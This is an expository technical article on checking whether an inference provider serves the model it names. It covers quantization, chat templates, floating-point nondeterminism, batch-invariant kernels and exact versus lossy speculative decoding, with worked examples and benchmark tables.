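# What counts as the same language model across quantization, kernels and serving choices

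## What a model name promises and what can change behind it

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word. The model's output depends mainly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. A fixed, named set of weights is called a checkpoint. Large models need expensive hardware, so most people who use one send requests over the internet to a provider, a company that runs the model and usually charges by the token. The provider may be the publisher, the organisation that trained and named the model, or somebody else. Publishers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, so a popular release soon has many providers. Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 29 providers on the Chinese service AI Ping in late 2025 in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, and 23 of them sold DeepSeek-V3/R1.

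Customers choose a model by putting a name such as "deepseek-v4-flash" in their request, and the reply usually includes the same name. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, August 2026), from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, treats such names as claims, because the customer normally sees only the text of the reply and some metadata that the provider controls.

It is less clear what the provider has claimed. A customer who pays for DeepSeek-V4-Flash might expect one particular file of weights, replies that match the publisher's own, or work of the same quality. In practice, a provider can meet one of these expectations without meeting the others, because a lot of software and hardware sits between a request and its reply.

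### From request to reply

Suppose a developer uses a coding assistant to rename a file. The assistant sends a model a request containing the developer's message and a description of one tool, a function that renames files. The request goes to an endpoint, which is an address at one provider that accepts requests for one model name.

The first step is routing, where the provider's software picks a machine for the request and, in some services, the model as well. The provider can send the request to a different checkpoint or a different model and still put the requested name in the reply.

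The machine now holds a list of messages, but the model learned from continuous text in which markers show where each speaker begins. A chat template converts the list into this format. In DeepSeek's V4 models, the template also changes what the text contains. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the publisher's technical report, describes a setting for reasoning effort, which is how much the model thinks before it answers. At the highest level, DeepSeek puts an extra instruction before the system prompt, telling the model to write out every intermediate step. DeepSeek keeps all of the model's earlier thinking in the text when the conversation involves tools, but in plain conversation it removes that thinking when the user sends a new message. A provider can write its own template, add instructions, or discard reasoning that the publisher would keep.

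A tokenizer then splits the sequence into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary, which for DeepSeek-V4 has about 128,000 entries. If a provider loads another release's tokenizer, or encodes a special marker as ordinary text, the model receives a sequence unlike those in its training data.

All these tokens must fit within the context limit, the maximum length the endpoint accepts. Long contexts take up memory, so a provider has a reason to set the limit below the publisher's and refuse or truncate longer requests. An endpoint's stated limit is not always its real one, and where the two differed, Li and colleagues went by the endpoint's observed behaviour.

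The next step is the forward pass, the arithmetic that runs the tokens through the layers of weights and produces a score for every entry in the vocabulary. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 43 layers and 284 billion parameters (individual weights), and it uses 13 billion of them to compute any one token. A provider can change this step by loading different weights, by applying quantization, which means storing or computing the numbers with fewer bits, or by using different kernels, the low-level programs that perform single operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip.

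The scores then have to become one token. The usual rule converts a score z for token i into a probability:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a temperature of zero stands for greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token. A second setting, top-p, limits the draw to the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A provider can override either setting, even when the customer has specified it. It can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. The software appends the chosen token to the sequence and runs the forward pass again, until the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches the output limit.

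The model's output is still raw text, and a parser has to extract a function name and arguments into a fixed structure before the assistant can rename the file. With V4, DeepSeek switched to an XML-based tool-call format because its experiments showed fewer errors that way. A provider that runs a parser written for an older format may return the tool call to the developer as ordinary text, in which case the file isn't renamed even though the model's output was correct.

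### The claim written out in full

The served model is this whole chain, from routing to parsing, and Wu and colleagues take it as the thing to test in preference to the weights alone. They write the provider's claim as a tuple:

C = (m, ν, q, φ, E)

Here m is the model family, ν the checkpoint or version, q the numerical precision, φ the decoding and serving settings, and E the behaviour of the API, such as the format of tool calls.

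DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, which DeepSeek released on 31 July 2026, is a good model to fill it in for, because so much about the model is public. The model card, which crusoeai's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* reproduces on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives the recommended settings. NVIDIA's *deepseek v4 flash 0731* adds the exact context length. Rarri (2026), a user who converted the release to another format, identifies the checkpoint most precisely, naming revision 7872f01b as the source in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731-NVFP4*. A revision identifies one state of a repository, whose files can otherwise change under the same title. Precision needs two entries because V4 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights sit in blocks called experts, only a few of which are used to compute each token, and DeepSeek stores those blocks with fewer bits per weight than the rest.

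| Part of the claim | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | Does "deepseek-v4-flash" contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| m, family | DeepSeek-V4, in the Flash size | Yes |
| ν, checkpoint | 0731 release, revision 7872f01b | No |
| q, precision | 4-bit floating point for the routed experts, 8-bit for the rest | No |
| φ, settings | Temperature 1.0; top-p 0.95 for agent work, otherwise 1.0; effort low, high or max; context of 1,048,576 tokens; output up to 384K tokens at high and max effort | No |
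| E, API behaviour | DeepSeek's own encoding and parsing scripts; XML-based tool calls; reasoning kept across turns when tools are in use | No |

The missing checkpoint matters because checkpoints in the same family can perform very differently. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4 Flash API into public beta* (2026) reported that the July update kept the Preview version's structure and size but that DeepSeek had retrained the model. DeepSeek reported scores of 7.3 for the Preview and 54.4 for the new checkpoint on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. Even the family can change if the publisher redirects the name. In September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) retired V4-Flash and temporarily pointed the old name at V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters and a different architecture.

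The suffix "0731" identifies the release but little else. Microsoft's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026) lists an output limit of 128k tokens, a third of what DeepSeek recommends for its two higher effort levels. SiliconFlow's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* lists 393K, which is almost certainly the same limit as DeepSeek's 384K (384 × 1,024 = 393,216). SiliconFlow also gives the precision as FP8, an 8-bit format, although the expert weights in the original release have 4 bits. This may be a harmless change of storage format or something more, and the label alone doesn't show which. Most sellers disclose even less. Of the seven routes to this model that Wu and colleagues examined, six had no declared precision, including DeepSeek's own API.

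Li and colleagues instead describe a "service object" that also includes the provider, price, speed, reliability and time of measurement, since all of these affect whether an application works. They also separate claims about a checkpoint, which need evidence about the exact released weights, from looser claims about a named variant or a whole family. A model name alone in a catalogue usually supports only the looser claims.

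A tuple with one value in each slot doesn't allow for the changes that providers of coding agents legitimately make without replacing the model, such as switching reasoning on and off, adding system prompts and changing sampling settings. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a claim as a model together with a finite list of authorised configurations, and calls a provider honest if it serves the model in any one of them. Someone still has to decide which configurations to authorise. For Qwen3.5-27B, the paper lists Qwen's own 8-bit release but counts Qwen's own 4-bit release as a substitute. That choice is defensible, since fewer bits generally mean larger errors, but a provider who served the 4-bit file could fairly reply that it came from the publisher under the same model name.

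### Five senses of "the same model"

Behind these disagreements lie at least five standards that a person might have in mind:

- Identical weight file: the provider has loaded the publisher's checkpoint, bit for bit.
- Bit-identical replies: the same request brings back the same characters.
- Identical output distribution: for every prompt, each possible reply has the same probability as it has in the reference deployment, the installation against which one compares an endpoint.
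- Distribution within a stated tolerance: the probabilities may differ, by no more than an agreed amount.
- Equal performance on tasks: the endpoint solves as many problems as the reference does.

The same weight file can be served with different settings. If two providers load the same 0731 checkpoint but use different templates or top-p values, their replies will follow different distributions. Even a single machine will generally give different replies to the same prompt at temperature 1.0, because the software draws tokens at random.

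Different files can also hold the same model in every respect that a customer could observe. *DeepSeek-V4* gives an example. During training, DeepSeek converts the 4-bit expert weights to an 8-bit format before computing with them. For the current weights this conversion loses nothing, because the 8-bit format has enough range to hold both the numbers and their scale factors. A file comparison would still report a mismatch, as it would between 1.5 and 1.50. *Model Merging* (2026) describes how a network's units can be reordered without changing the function it computes. Suppose a layer has two hidden units with values a and b, and the next layer computes 2a + 3b. If the two units are swapped and the 2 and the 3 are swapped as well, the sum stays the same. A large network allows an enormous number of such reorderings. Each gives a different file for the same function, apart from rounding,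 which can depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers.

Two endpoints can return the same token even when their probability distributions differ. Suppose three tokens are possible at some point in a reply, and the reference gives them probabilities P = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) while another endpoint gives them Q = (0.60, 0.28, 0.12). Under greedy decoding, both always pick the first token, so a customer comparing them at temperature zero would see identical output at this position.

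Putting a number on the difference takes a distance measure, and two are common in this field. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)| = ½ (0.10 + 0.08 + 0.02) = 0.10

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Here that event is the appearance of the first token, which has probability 0.70 under P and 0.60 under Q, so the distance is 0.10. At that distance, someone who sees one token and guesses which of two equally likely endpoints produced it will be right at most 55 per cent of the time.

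Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, weights the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities by how often each token occurs under P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(i) ln(p(i)/q(i)) = 0.70 ln(0.70/0.60) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.28) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.12)

The three terms are 0.1079, −0.0673 and −0.0182, so KL(P‖Q) is 0.0224 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The measure is not symmetric, and KL(Q‖P) is 0.0236 nats. KL(P‖Q) is the average evidence against Q from each token drawn from P. At 0.0224 nats per token, an observer typically needs about 134 independent draws before the odds in favour of P reach 20 to 1.

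The two measures can give very different results. If top-p is set to 0.85 for P and the weights are left unchanged, the software drops the third token and rescales the other two to 0.78 and 0.22. The total variation distance from P is 0.10, the same as before. KL divergence from P to the new distribution is infinite, because a token with probability 0.10 under P now has probability zero. A seller who promised to stay "within 0.1" would have kept the promise under total variation distance but broken it under KL divergence.

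A tolerance must also specify whether it applies per token or per reply, because an endpoint's small differences per token can add up to a large difference over a whole reply. If every position in a 500-token reply differed as P and Q do, the divergence for the whole reply would be 500 × 0.0224, or about 11 nats, and a single reply would usually be enough to identify its source at odds of tens of thousands to one.

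Two endpoints that are each within 0.10 of a reference in total variation distance may be up to 0.20 from each other, so a standard that allows some tolerance makes sense only relative to an agreed reference. Models with similar outputs can also differ internally. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) presents a construction of two models whose outputs have a small KL divergence but whose internal representations are highly dissimilar.

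Distance from one reference configuration, however well measured, is a poor guide to whether a model's weights have changed, because a tolerance that passes every honest provider may be too wide to catch an altered model. Lu and colleagues measured how far a coding agent's behaviour moved from the default deployment of Qwen3.5-27B, on a standardised scale. Three authorised configurations with the original weights had median distances between 4.6 and 13.5. Three versions with altered weights had medians between 1.7 and 3.1: the official 4-bit release, an edit designed to preserve behaviour, and a version edited to stop refusing requests. The smallest tolerance that passed every authorised configuration caught none of the altered versions. Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, had the same problem with a different statistical test, which could reject an endpoint when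 its configuration had changed but its model had not.

Equal performance on tasks is the loosest of the five standards and often the one that customers care about. NVIDIA published a 4-bit version of the V4-Flash Preview, with these scores beside its own run of the original:

| Benchmark | Original | NVIDIA's 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR | 0.658 | 0.655 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 0.943 | 0.942 |
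| SciCode | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| IFBench | 0.788 | 0.795 |

Although the weights differ, the scores are almost the same. But two models that both score 0.481 on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, may have solved different problems. A developer whose product depends on one particular behaviour may also notice a change that doesn't show up in average scores on four benchmarks.

An endpoint with exactly the right distribution can also do worse at long tasks if it is slow or has rate limits, because an agent that runs out of time fails the task. Wu and colleagues list slow responses and rate limits among the reasons benchmark results cannot stand in for a comparison of models.

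### Who can run a reference

Four of the five standards compare an endpoint's behaviour with a reference, and the fifth compares two files. For an open-weight model, outsiders can obtain both the file and the reference behaviour. On the day the 0731 checkpoint was released, Willison (2026) noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* that it is a public download of 167 GB. The model card includes a command that serves it on one machine with four NVIDIA GB300 chips. Whoever runs it controls the precision and the settings and can read the probability of every token, whereas many commercial endpoints return only text.

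Most customers lack the hardware for such a reference, and some models need far more of it. Wu and colleagues cite a minimum of 16 GPUs for Kimi K2, another large open-weight model, at a context of 128K tokens. An outsider's installation also has its own kernels and settings, so a mismatch with a provider may come from either side. Wu and colleagues used DeepSeek's official API as their reference and had to assume that it was authentic. DeepSeek retired V4-Flash in September, so anyone who wants to repeat their comparison has to find or build an installation from the weights, which is possible only because DeepSeek published them.

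The publisher of a closed model keeps the weights, so the only reference is an endpoint that the publisher runs or has licensed. Lu and colleagues define a claim to serve a closed model as referring to the first-party endpoint, whereas a claim to serve an open-weight model refers to the public checkpoint. In their experiments they reached five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic through a commercial gateway, so their picture of honest behaviour depends on the gateway having served the models requested. The definition works tolerably well for checking a reseller, whose replies a customer can compare with the publisher's. It is little use for checking the publisher, because if OpenAI or Anthropic changes what it serves under a name, the reference changes too. A customer can then compare the new replies only with saved copies of the old ones.

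A provider could commit to one set of weights without releasing them. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model, a short string that would almost certainly change if a single bit of the weights changed. Outsiders can't generate replies from a hash, so they would still depend on the provider for proof that the committed weights produced the answers they received.

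## Identical requests with different replies because of kernels and batch size

A saved reply can show that a model has changed only if the unchanged model would give the same reply again, and it may not, even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model, and generating 1,000 tokens each time at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

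All 1,000 replies had the same first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave "New York City". The 992 later diverged from one another. Two replies chosen at random would match less than 8 per cent of the time, so a customer who treated any difference in text as proof of a different model would nearly always conclude, wrongly, that an unchanged server had switched models.

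### How traffic changes the arithmetic

Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so a computer has to round after almost every addition. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format so coarse that the next number it can hold after 1.0 is 1.0078125. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two orders:

(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1.0 = 0.0043 + 1.0 = 1.0078125

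(0.0016 + 1.0) + 0.0027 = 1.0 + 0.0027 = 1.0

The exact sum is 1.0043, which is slightly closer to 1.0078125 than to 1.0. In the first order, the two small numbers are added together first, and their sum is large enough for the total to round up. In the second, they are added to 1.0 one at a time, and the total rounds back to 1.0 each time. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result for these three numbers, but not for every three.

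One entry in a model's matrix products can be a sum of thousands of terms, which a GPU divides among many cores. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result had identical bits, because the kernel combined the partial sums in a fixed order. The company considers the unpredictable order in which cores finish an incomplete explanation for varying replies. Yuan and colleagues' paper gives that explanation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports an exception in a kernel that unpacks integer-quantized weights, where the cores add their results in whatever order they finish. The other kernels tested were repeatable.

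The fixed order of addition depends on the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. A large batch has enough sums for every core to compute whole ones. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum into pieces, has several cores add them separately, and combines the partial results. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a matrix product with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, divided into tiles of 128 by 128, provides work for only 64 of an H100 GPU's 132 cores. Splitting the sums keeps more cores busy but changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding.

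Cankaya found that the content of the other requests in a batch never affected the reply to the first one, but the number of them usually did. That number depends on how many people are using the service at the time, which a customer can't see or control.

### From a rounding error to a different reply

Errors of this size are too small to change most tokens. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the best and second-best token at 2.6 million positions. The median gap was between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model, and even at 4 nats the first token is about 55 times as probable as the second. But at about 1 per cent of positions the gap was below 0.1 nats, which makes the two tokens almost equally probable. A reply of 1,000 tokens would have about ten such positions. Moving a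 BF16 model from one type of GPU to another shifted the gap by a median of 0.063 nats, enough to change which token ranks first at many of them.

Yuan and colleagues show one of these reversals. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run, with the same question and the same text so far, it gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent.

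The chosen token then becomes part of the input for every later one, so the two replies diverge. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time and then again under load. The paired replies commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most had almost no consecutive matching tokens.

Replies that differ in wording often give the same answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark at three levels of load. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, while accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent. Refusals also rarely change. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* puts genuine changes in behaviour caused by batching at about 0.16 per cent of cases.

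### Batch-invariant kernels

A kernel is batch-invariant if it produces the same bits for a request whatever the batch size. Most operations in a forward pass already have this property because they treat each number separately. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations that add up many numbers to make them batch-invariant.

Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent a token, which requires summing their squares. The new kernel always computes a token's whole sum on one core. Some cores stay idle when the batch is small, but the operation is then so short that the delay hardly matters.

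For matrix multiplication, the kernel uses one tile size and one type of chip instruction for every batch, and never splits a sum. The company found it about 20 per cent slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's own library. Gond and colleagues measured a larger gap on one matrix shape from Llama-3.1-8B, where the kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second and cuBLAS at 527 trillion.

Attention is harder to make batch-invariant. It combines information from all the earlier tokens, whose intermediate results the server stores in the KV cache. When a model writes one token at a time in a long conversation, a kernel that never split its sums would leave most of the GPU idle. An ordinary kernel uses as many pieces as it needs to fill the GPU, and might split 1,000 cached tokens into four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of a piece instead, so 1,000 tokens always become three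 pieces of 256 and one of 232.

The kernel must also treat cached and new tokens alike. Suppose it works in blocks of 32 and has 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones. If it handles the two sets separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, but all 128 tokens together fit in four blocks, so the kernel groups its additions differently. The company solves this by writing the new tokens into the cache before attention starts, which keeps the layout the same however the server divides the request.

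With all three kernels in place, the 1,000 Feynman replies were identical. The company measured the slowdown on a much smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, which produced 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42.

### Differences between GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels remove the effect of traffic on one installation, but they don't make different installations give the same replies. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., NeurIPS) measured how much results can differ between installations running the same model. It tested four models with greedy decoding under 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives standard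 deviations across the 12 set-ups on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy in BF16 (points) | Accuracy in FP32 (points) | Reply length in BF16 (tokens) | Reply length in FP32 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
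| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer and so encounter many more near-ties. The 9 per cent figure comes from only 30 problems, where one answer is worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points is fewer than three answers. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points. The text varied far more than the score. In BF16, nearly every MATH500 problem got at least two different replies across the 12 set-ups, compared with fewer than 6 per cent in FP32.

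It is hard to attribute the variation to any one part of the set-up. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities varied somewhat more on the A100 than on the L40S, and more with small batches than with large ones. Going from two GPUs to four generally increased the variation on the L40S but not on the A100. They found no clear pattern of this kind in accuracy.

FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, so they also built LayerCast, which stores weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. Cooper and colleagues tested it on single A100, L40S and H100 GPUs with three models and four benchmarks. In ordinary BF16, between 31 and 100 per cent of problems gave different text on at least two of the GPUs. LayerCast reduced this to 0.51 per cent or less, but five of the 12 model and benchmark combinations still had some differences. Higher precision alone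 can't eliminate them, because the share of tokens at risk is proportional to the size of the error, so ten times the precision still leaves about a tenth as many reversals.

Cooper and colleagues therefore also fixed the order of addition in the matrix multiplications, using only arithmetic that every GPU must round the same way. This removed the differences in 11 of the 12 combinations. One problem remained in the last, which they traced to an attention kernel they had not replaced. The method does not use tensor cores, the parts of the chip built for fast matrix arithmetic.

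The template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt, so runs on either side of midnight received different inputs. The change of date alone made up to 37.6 per cent of problems appear to differ between GPUs.

### How common deterministic serving has become

SGLang and vLLM, the two popular open-source programs for serving models, have both adopted batch-invariant kernels, but operators have to switch them on. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's version in the same month as the Feynman experiment. It reported an average slowdown of 34 per cent and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still described its mode as beta in November 2026, although the mode now works on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips and the developers have tested it on models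 as large as DeepSeek-V3.1.

Later measurements found a larger slowdown. Xin and colleagues found that the two deterministic modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings on servers with several GPUs. The highest ratios come from runs in which requests arrived faster than the slower mode could handle them and a queue built up. Determinism can also slow replies for customers who didn't request it. Gond and colleagues had SGLang process 11 ordinary requests together at 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a deterministic reply, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and total throughput fell to 415 tokens per second. Faster batch-invariant kernels might reduce the slowdown, but engineers would have to develop and maintain them for particular models and chips. Gond and colleagues suggest that this burden may be why operators mostly keep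 deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

Several designs from 2026 add less overhead. Gond and colleagues' LLM-42 generates tokens with the fast kernels, recomputes them in blocks of fixed shape, and goes back to the last matching token if the results differ. It runs this check only for requests that need determinism. *CoRun* (2026), which pads batches to a fixed size, reports that LLM-42 performs worse than ordinary batch-invariant kernels when every request needs determinism. Detent keeps the fast kernels but fixes the few values, normally read from the batch, that the server uses to choose among those kernels. Xin and colleagues measured its latency at 1.04 to 1.17 times that of the standard settings.

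*DeepSeek-V4* provides the best evidence that batch-invariant kernels are practical for a large developer. It describes such kernels for the entire model, with "minimal performance overhead". To generate tokens, DeepSeek uses two attention kernels, and it designed the second to add numbers in the same order as the first.

A deterministic mode can also fail to give identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call a mode deterministic only if, with the model and deployment fixed, two requests with the same prompt and random seed produce bit-for-bit identical scores at every position both reach. They varied the batch size, how the server divided the prompt, and its use of cached text. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison with both attention kernels they tried. SGLang's mode did so with one kernel. With the other, they compared the scores computed while writing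 a reply with those computed by reading the finished reply back in, and only 3 of 384 cases matched. An auditor who recomputes a finished reply in one pass makes this same comparison.

On Gemma3-4B, both programs' modes produced mismatches in every kind of test. Qin and colleagues regard the mismatches as limits of scope, not necessarily bugs. That seems fair in vLLM's case, because its list of tested models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3.

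### Whether identical bits should be the standard

One could require an endpoint to exactly repeat its own replies or match the publisher's. Repetition alone is weak evidence about the model, because a provider that quietly loaded 4-bit weights could return the same reply every time. Qin and colleagues note that a system could meet their definition and still compute the wrong outputs.

Matching the publisher's replies exactly would be strong evidence, but honest providers would fail that test today. Two providers with the same weights, software and prompt will usually produce some different text if one uses A100s and the other H100s. Batch-invariant kernels wouldn't prevent this, since Xin and colleagues' guarantee, for example, holds only within one deployment with fixed settings. The publisher might even fail to match its own earlier replies after routine maintenance. Cankaya found that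 a major update to NVIDIA's software changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent on the same type of GPU. Requiring identical bits would in effect force every provider to use the publisher's chips and software versions.

The argument for requiring identical outputs is that any tolerance leaves room for changes that nobody can detect. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that settles disputes by rerunning the request and checking that the outputs match, and argues that a single differing bit would make it hard to tell honest operators from dishonest ones. Cankaya considers audits between rival states, in which an operator might hide messages or unreported computation in what looks like rounding error. A commercial provider might hide a lightly edited set of weights. This is a realistic possibility, since Lu and colleagues' altered versions of Qwen3.5-27B stayed closer to the default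 than honest configurations did. Real faults can also be mistaken for noise, as a compiler fault at Anthropic was in 2025.

Whether a tolerance hides a change depends on how much the change affects the outputs. In Cankaya's tests, numerical precision had the largest effect, followed by the attention software and the type of GPU, with batch size among the smallest. A tolerance set just above the variation between honest providers' GPUs could therefore catch many cases of heavy quantization, but it would miss a change that affected the outputs no more than switching GPUs does.

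Cankaya proposes a way to make exact checks without slower kernels. The provider records the type of GPU, the exact weights, how the model is divided among GPUs, the software versions, and the batch size at every step. An auditor can then repeat the calculation in the same order and expect the same bits, provided that no kernel adds numbers in the order the cores finish. The auditor doesn't need the same GPU, because Cankaya's emulator reproduced the main blocks of Qwen3-4B, a small model, bit for bit on an ordinary processor. The auditor can also check a random sample instead of every record. If a provider misreported one record in 1,000, a sample of 3,200 would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record.

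This seems to me the wrong place for a universal rule but a reasonable thing for a provider to promise about its own installation.

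## Speculative decoding that preserves the output distribution and variants that do not

In its original form, speculative decoding lets a provider use a second, much smaller model to write most of a reply without changing the probability of any possible reply. Later variants relax the rule that guarantees this, so the small model influences how likely each reply is.

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes a few tokens, and the target model, which is the one the customer requested, scores them all in one forward pass. This saves time because, at low load, a chip spends longer reading a large model's weights from memory than doing arithmetic with them, so scoring several tokens takes about as long as producing one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large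 Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, developed the method independently. Chen and colleagues used a draft model with 4 billion parameters to speed up Chinchilla, which has 70 billion, and cut the time per token from 14.1 milliseconds to 7.5 on a summarisation task and 5.7 on a programming task.

### The exact rule and why it works

Let q(x) be the probability that the draft model gives to token x, and p(x) the probability that the target model gives it. The server draws x from q and accepts it with probability

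min(1, p(x)/q(x))

If the server rejects x, it draws a replacement y with probability proportional to max(0, p(y) − q(y)), so the replacement is always a token to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the target model did. It then discards the rest of the draft and starts a new one. If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one extra token from the target model.

A token x can enter the reply in two ways. The draft model may propose it and the server accept it, which has probability

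q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x))

Otherwise, the server rejects a proposal and draws x as the replacement. The total probability of a rejection is R = 1 − Σ min(p(y), q(y)). Because the p(y) add up to 1, R also equals Σ max(0, p(y) − q(y)), which is the number that normalises the replacement probabilities. It cancels:

R · max(0, p(x) − q(x))/R = max(0, p(x) − q(x))

The two probabilities add up to min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x). This holds at every position, whatever the text so far, so whole replies also have the target model's distribution.

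Suppose there are two possible tokens, A and B, with draft probabilities q = (0.6, 0.4) and target probabilities p = (0.5, 0.5). The draft model proposes A 60 per cent of the time, and the server accepts five-sixths of those proposals, so A appears with probability 0.5. In the other 10 per cent of cases where the draft model proposes A, the server rejects it and outputs B instead. The server accepts every proposal of B, so B appears with probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

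The rejection probability, 0.1, is the total variation distance between p and q. A worse draft model causes more rejections and slower replies, but it doesn't change the output distribution. Leviathan and colleagues point out that even a draft model that picked tokens at random would leave the output distribution unchanged.

### Accepting any plausible token

Now suppose the server accepts any token whose target probability exceeds 0.3. Both tokens pass, so the server accepts every proposal and the output follows the draft model's distribution, (0.6, 0.4). The output would still be (0.6, 0.4) if the target probabilities were (0.35, 0.65), although B would then be almost twice as likely as A under the target model. Under this rule, the target probabilities determine only which tokens are allowed. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) shows that, in general, if a server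 accepts every token in an allowed set and rejects all others, the output follows the draft distribution, restricted to that set and rescaled.

A well-known rule of this kind is typical acceptance, which Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Medusa*, proposed for a system that drafts with small extra output layers on the target model. It accepts a token if

p(x) > min(ε, δ · exp(−H))

Here H is the entropy of the target distribution, and the operator chooses ε and δ. H is high when many tokens are about equally likely. The threshold falls as H rises, so the server accepts less probable tokens in those cases. At each step the server also accepts the target model's most probable token unconditionally, whereas exact sampling would draw one at random.

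Cai and colleagues argue that people use temperature only to adjust how creative a reply is, and that it is "typically unnecessary to match the distribution of the original model". They had GPT-4 grade replies to writing and role-play prompts. At higher values of ε, replies generated with typical acceptance scored about as well as those from random sampling.

Results were worse on harder tasks. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* tested Llama-3.1-8B with EAGLE-3, a common type of draft model that takes the target model's internal states as input. The table compares typical acceptance with two exact methods. The second exact method uses the same kind of threshold to remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Scores are percentages, and those for the two threshold methods are averages over several settings.

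| Method | MATH (mathematics) | MBPP+ (programming) | INCLUDE (multilingual) | BFCL (tool use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 73.2 | 59.3 | 35.5 | 86.0 |
| Exact rule, unlikely tokens removed | 76.1 | 62.2 | 36.7 | 86.3 |
| Typical acceptance | 69.8 | 56.9 | 27.9 | 81.4 |

Removing unlikely tokens alone improves the scores. A relaxed rule that also removes them can therefore seem harmless when compared with ordinary sampling, even though it does worse than the exact rule with the same tokens removed. Typical acceptance was 16 per cent faster than the plain exact rule on MATH, but less than 1 per cent faster on BFCL, where it lost 4.6 points.

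### Milder relaxations

Leviathan and colleagues proposed a more limited relaxation in their original paper. They multiply q(x) by a lenience factor l, between 0 and 1, before comparing it with p(x):

min(1, p(x)/(l · q(x)))

No token can then appear with more than 1/l times its target probability. This cap is loose, since at l = 0.5 a token with a target probability of 0.5 could appear every time. For a translation task, they estimated that reducing l from 1 to 0.1 would raise the speed-up from 2.5 to 5 times.

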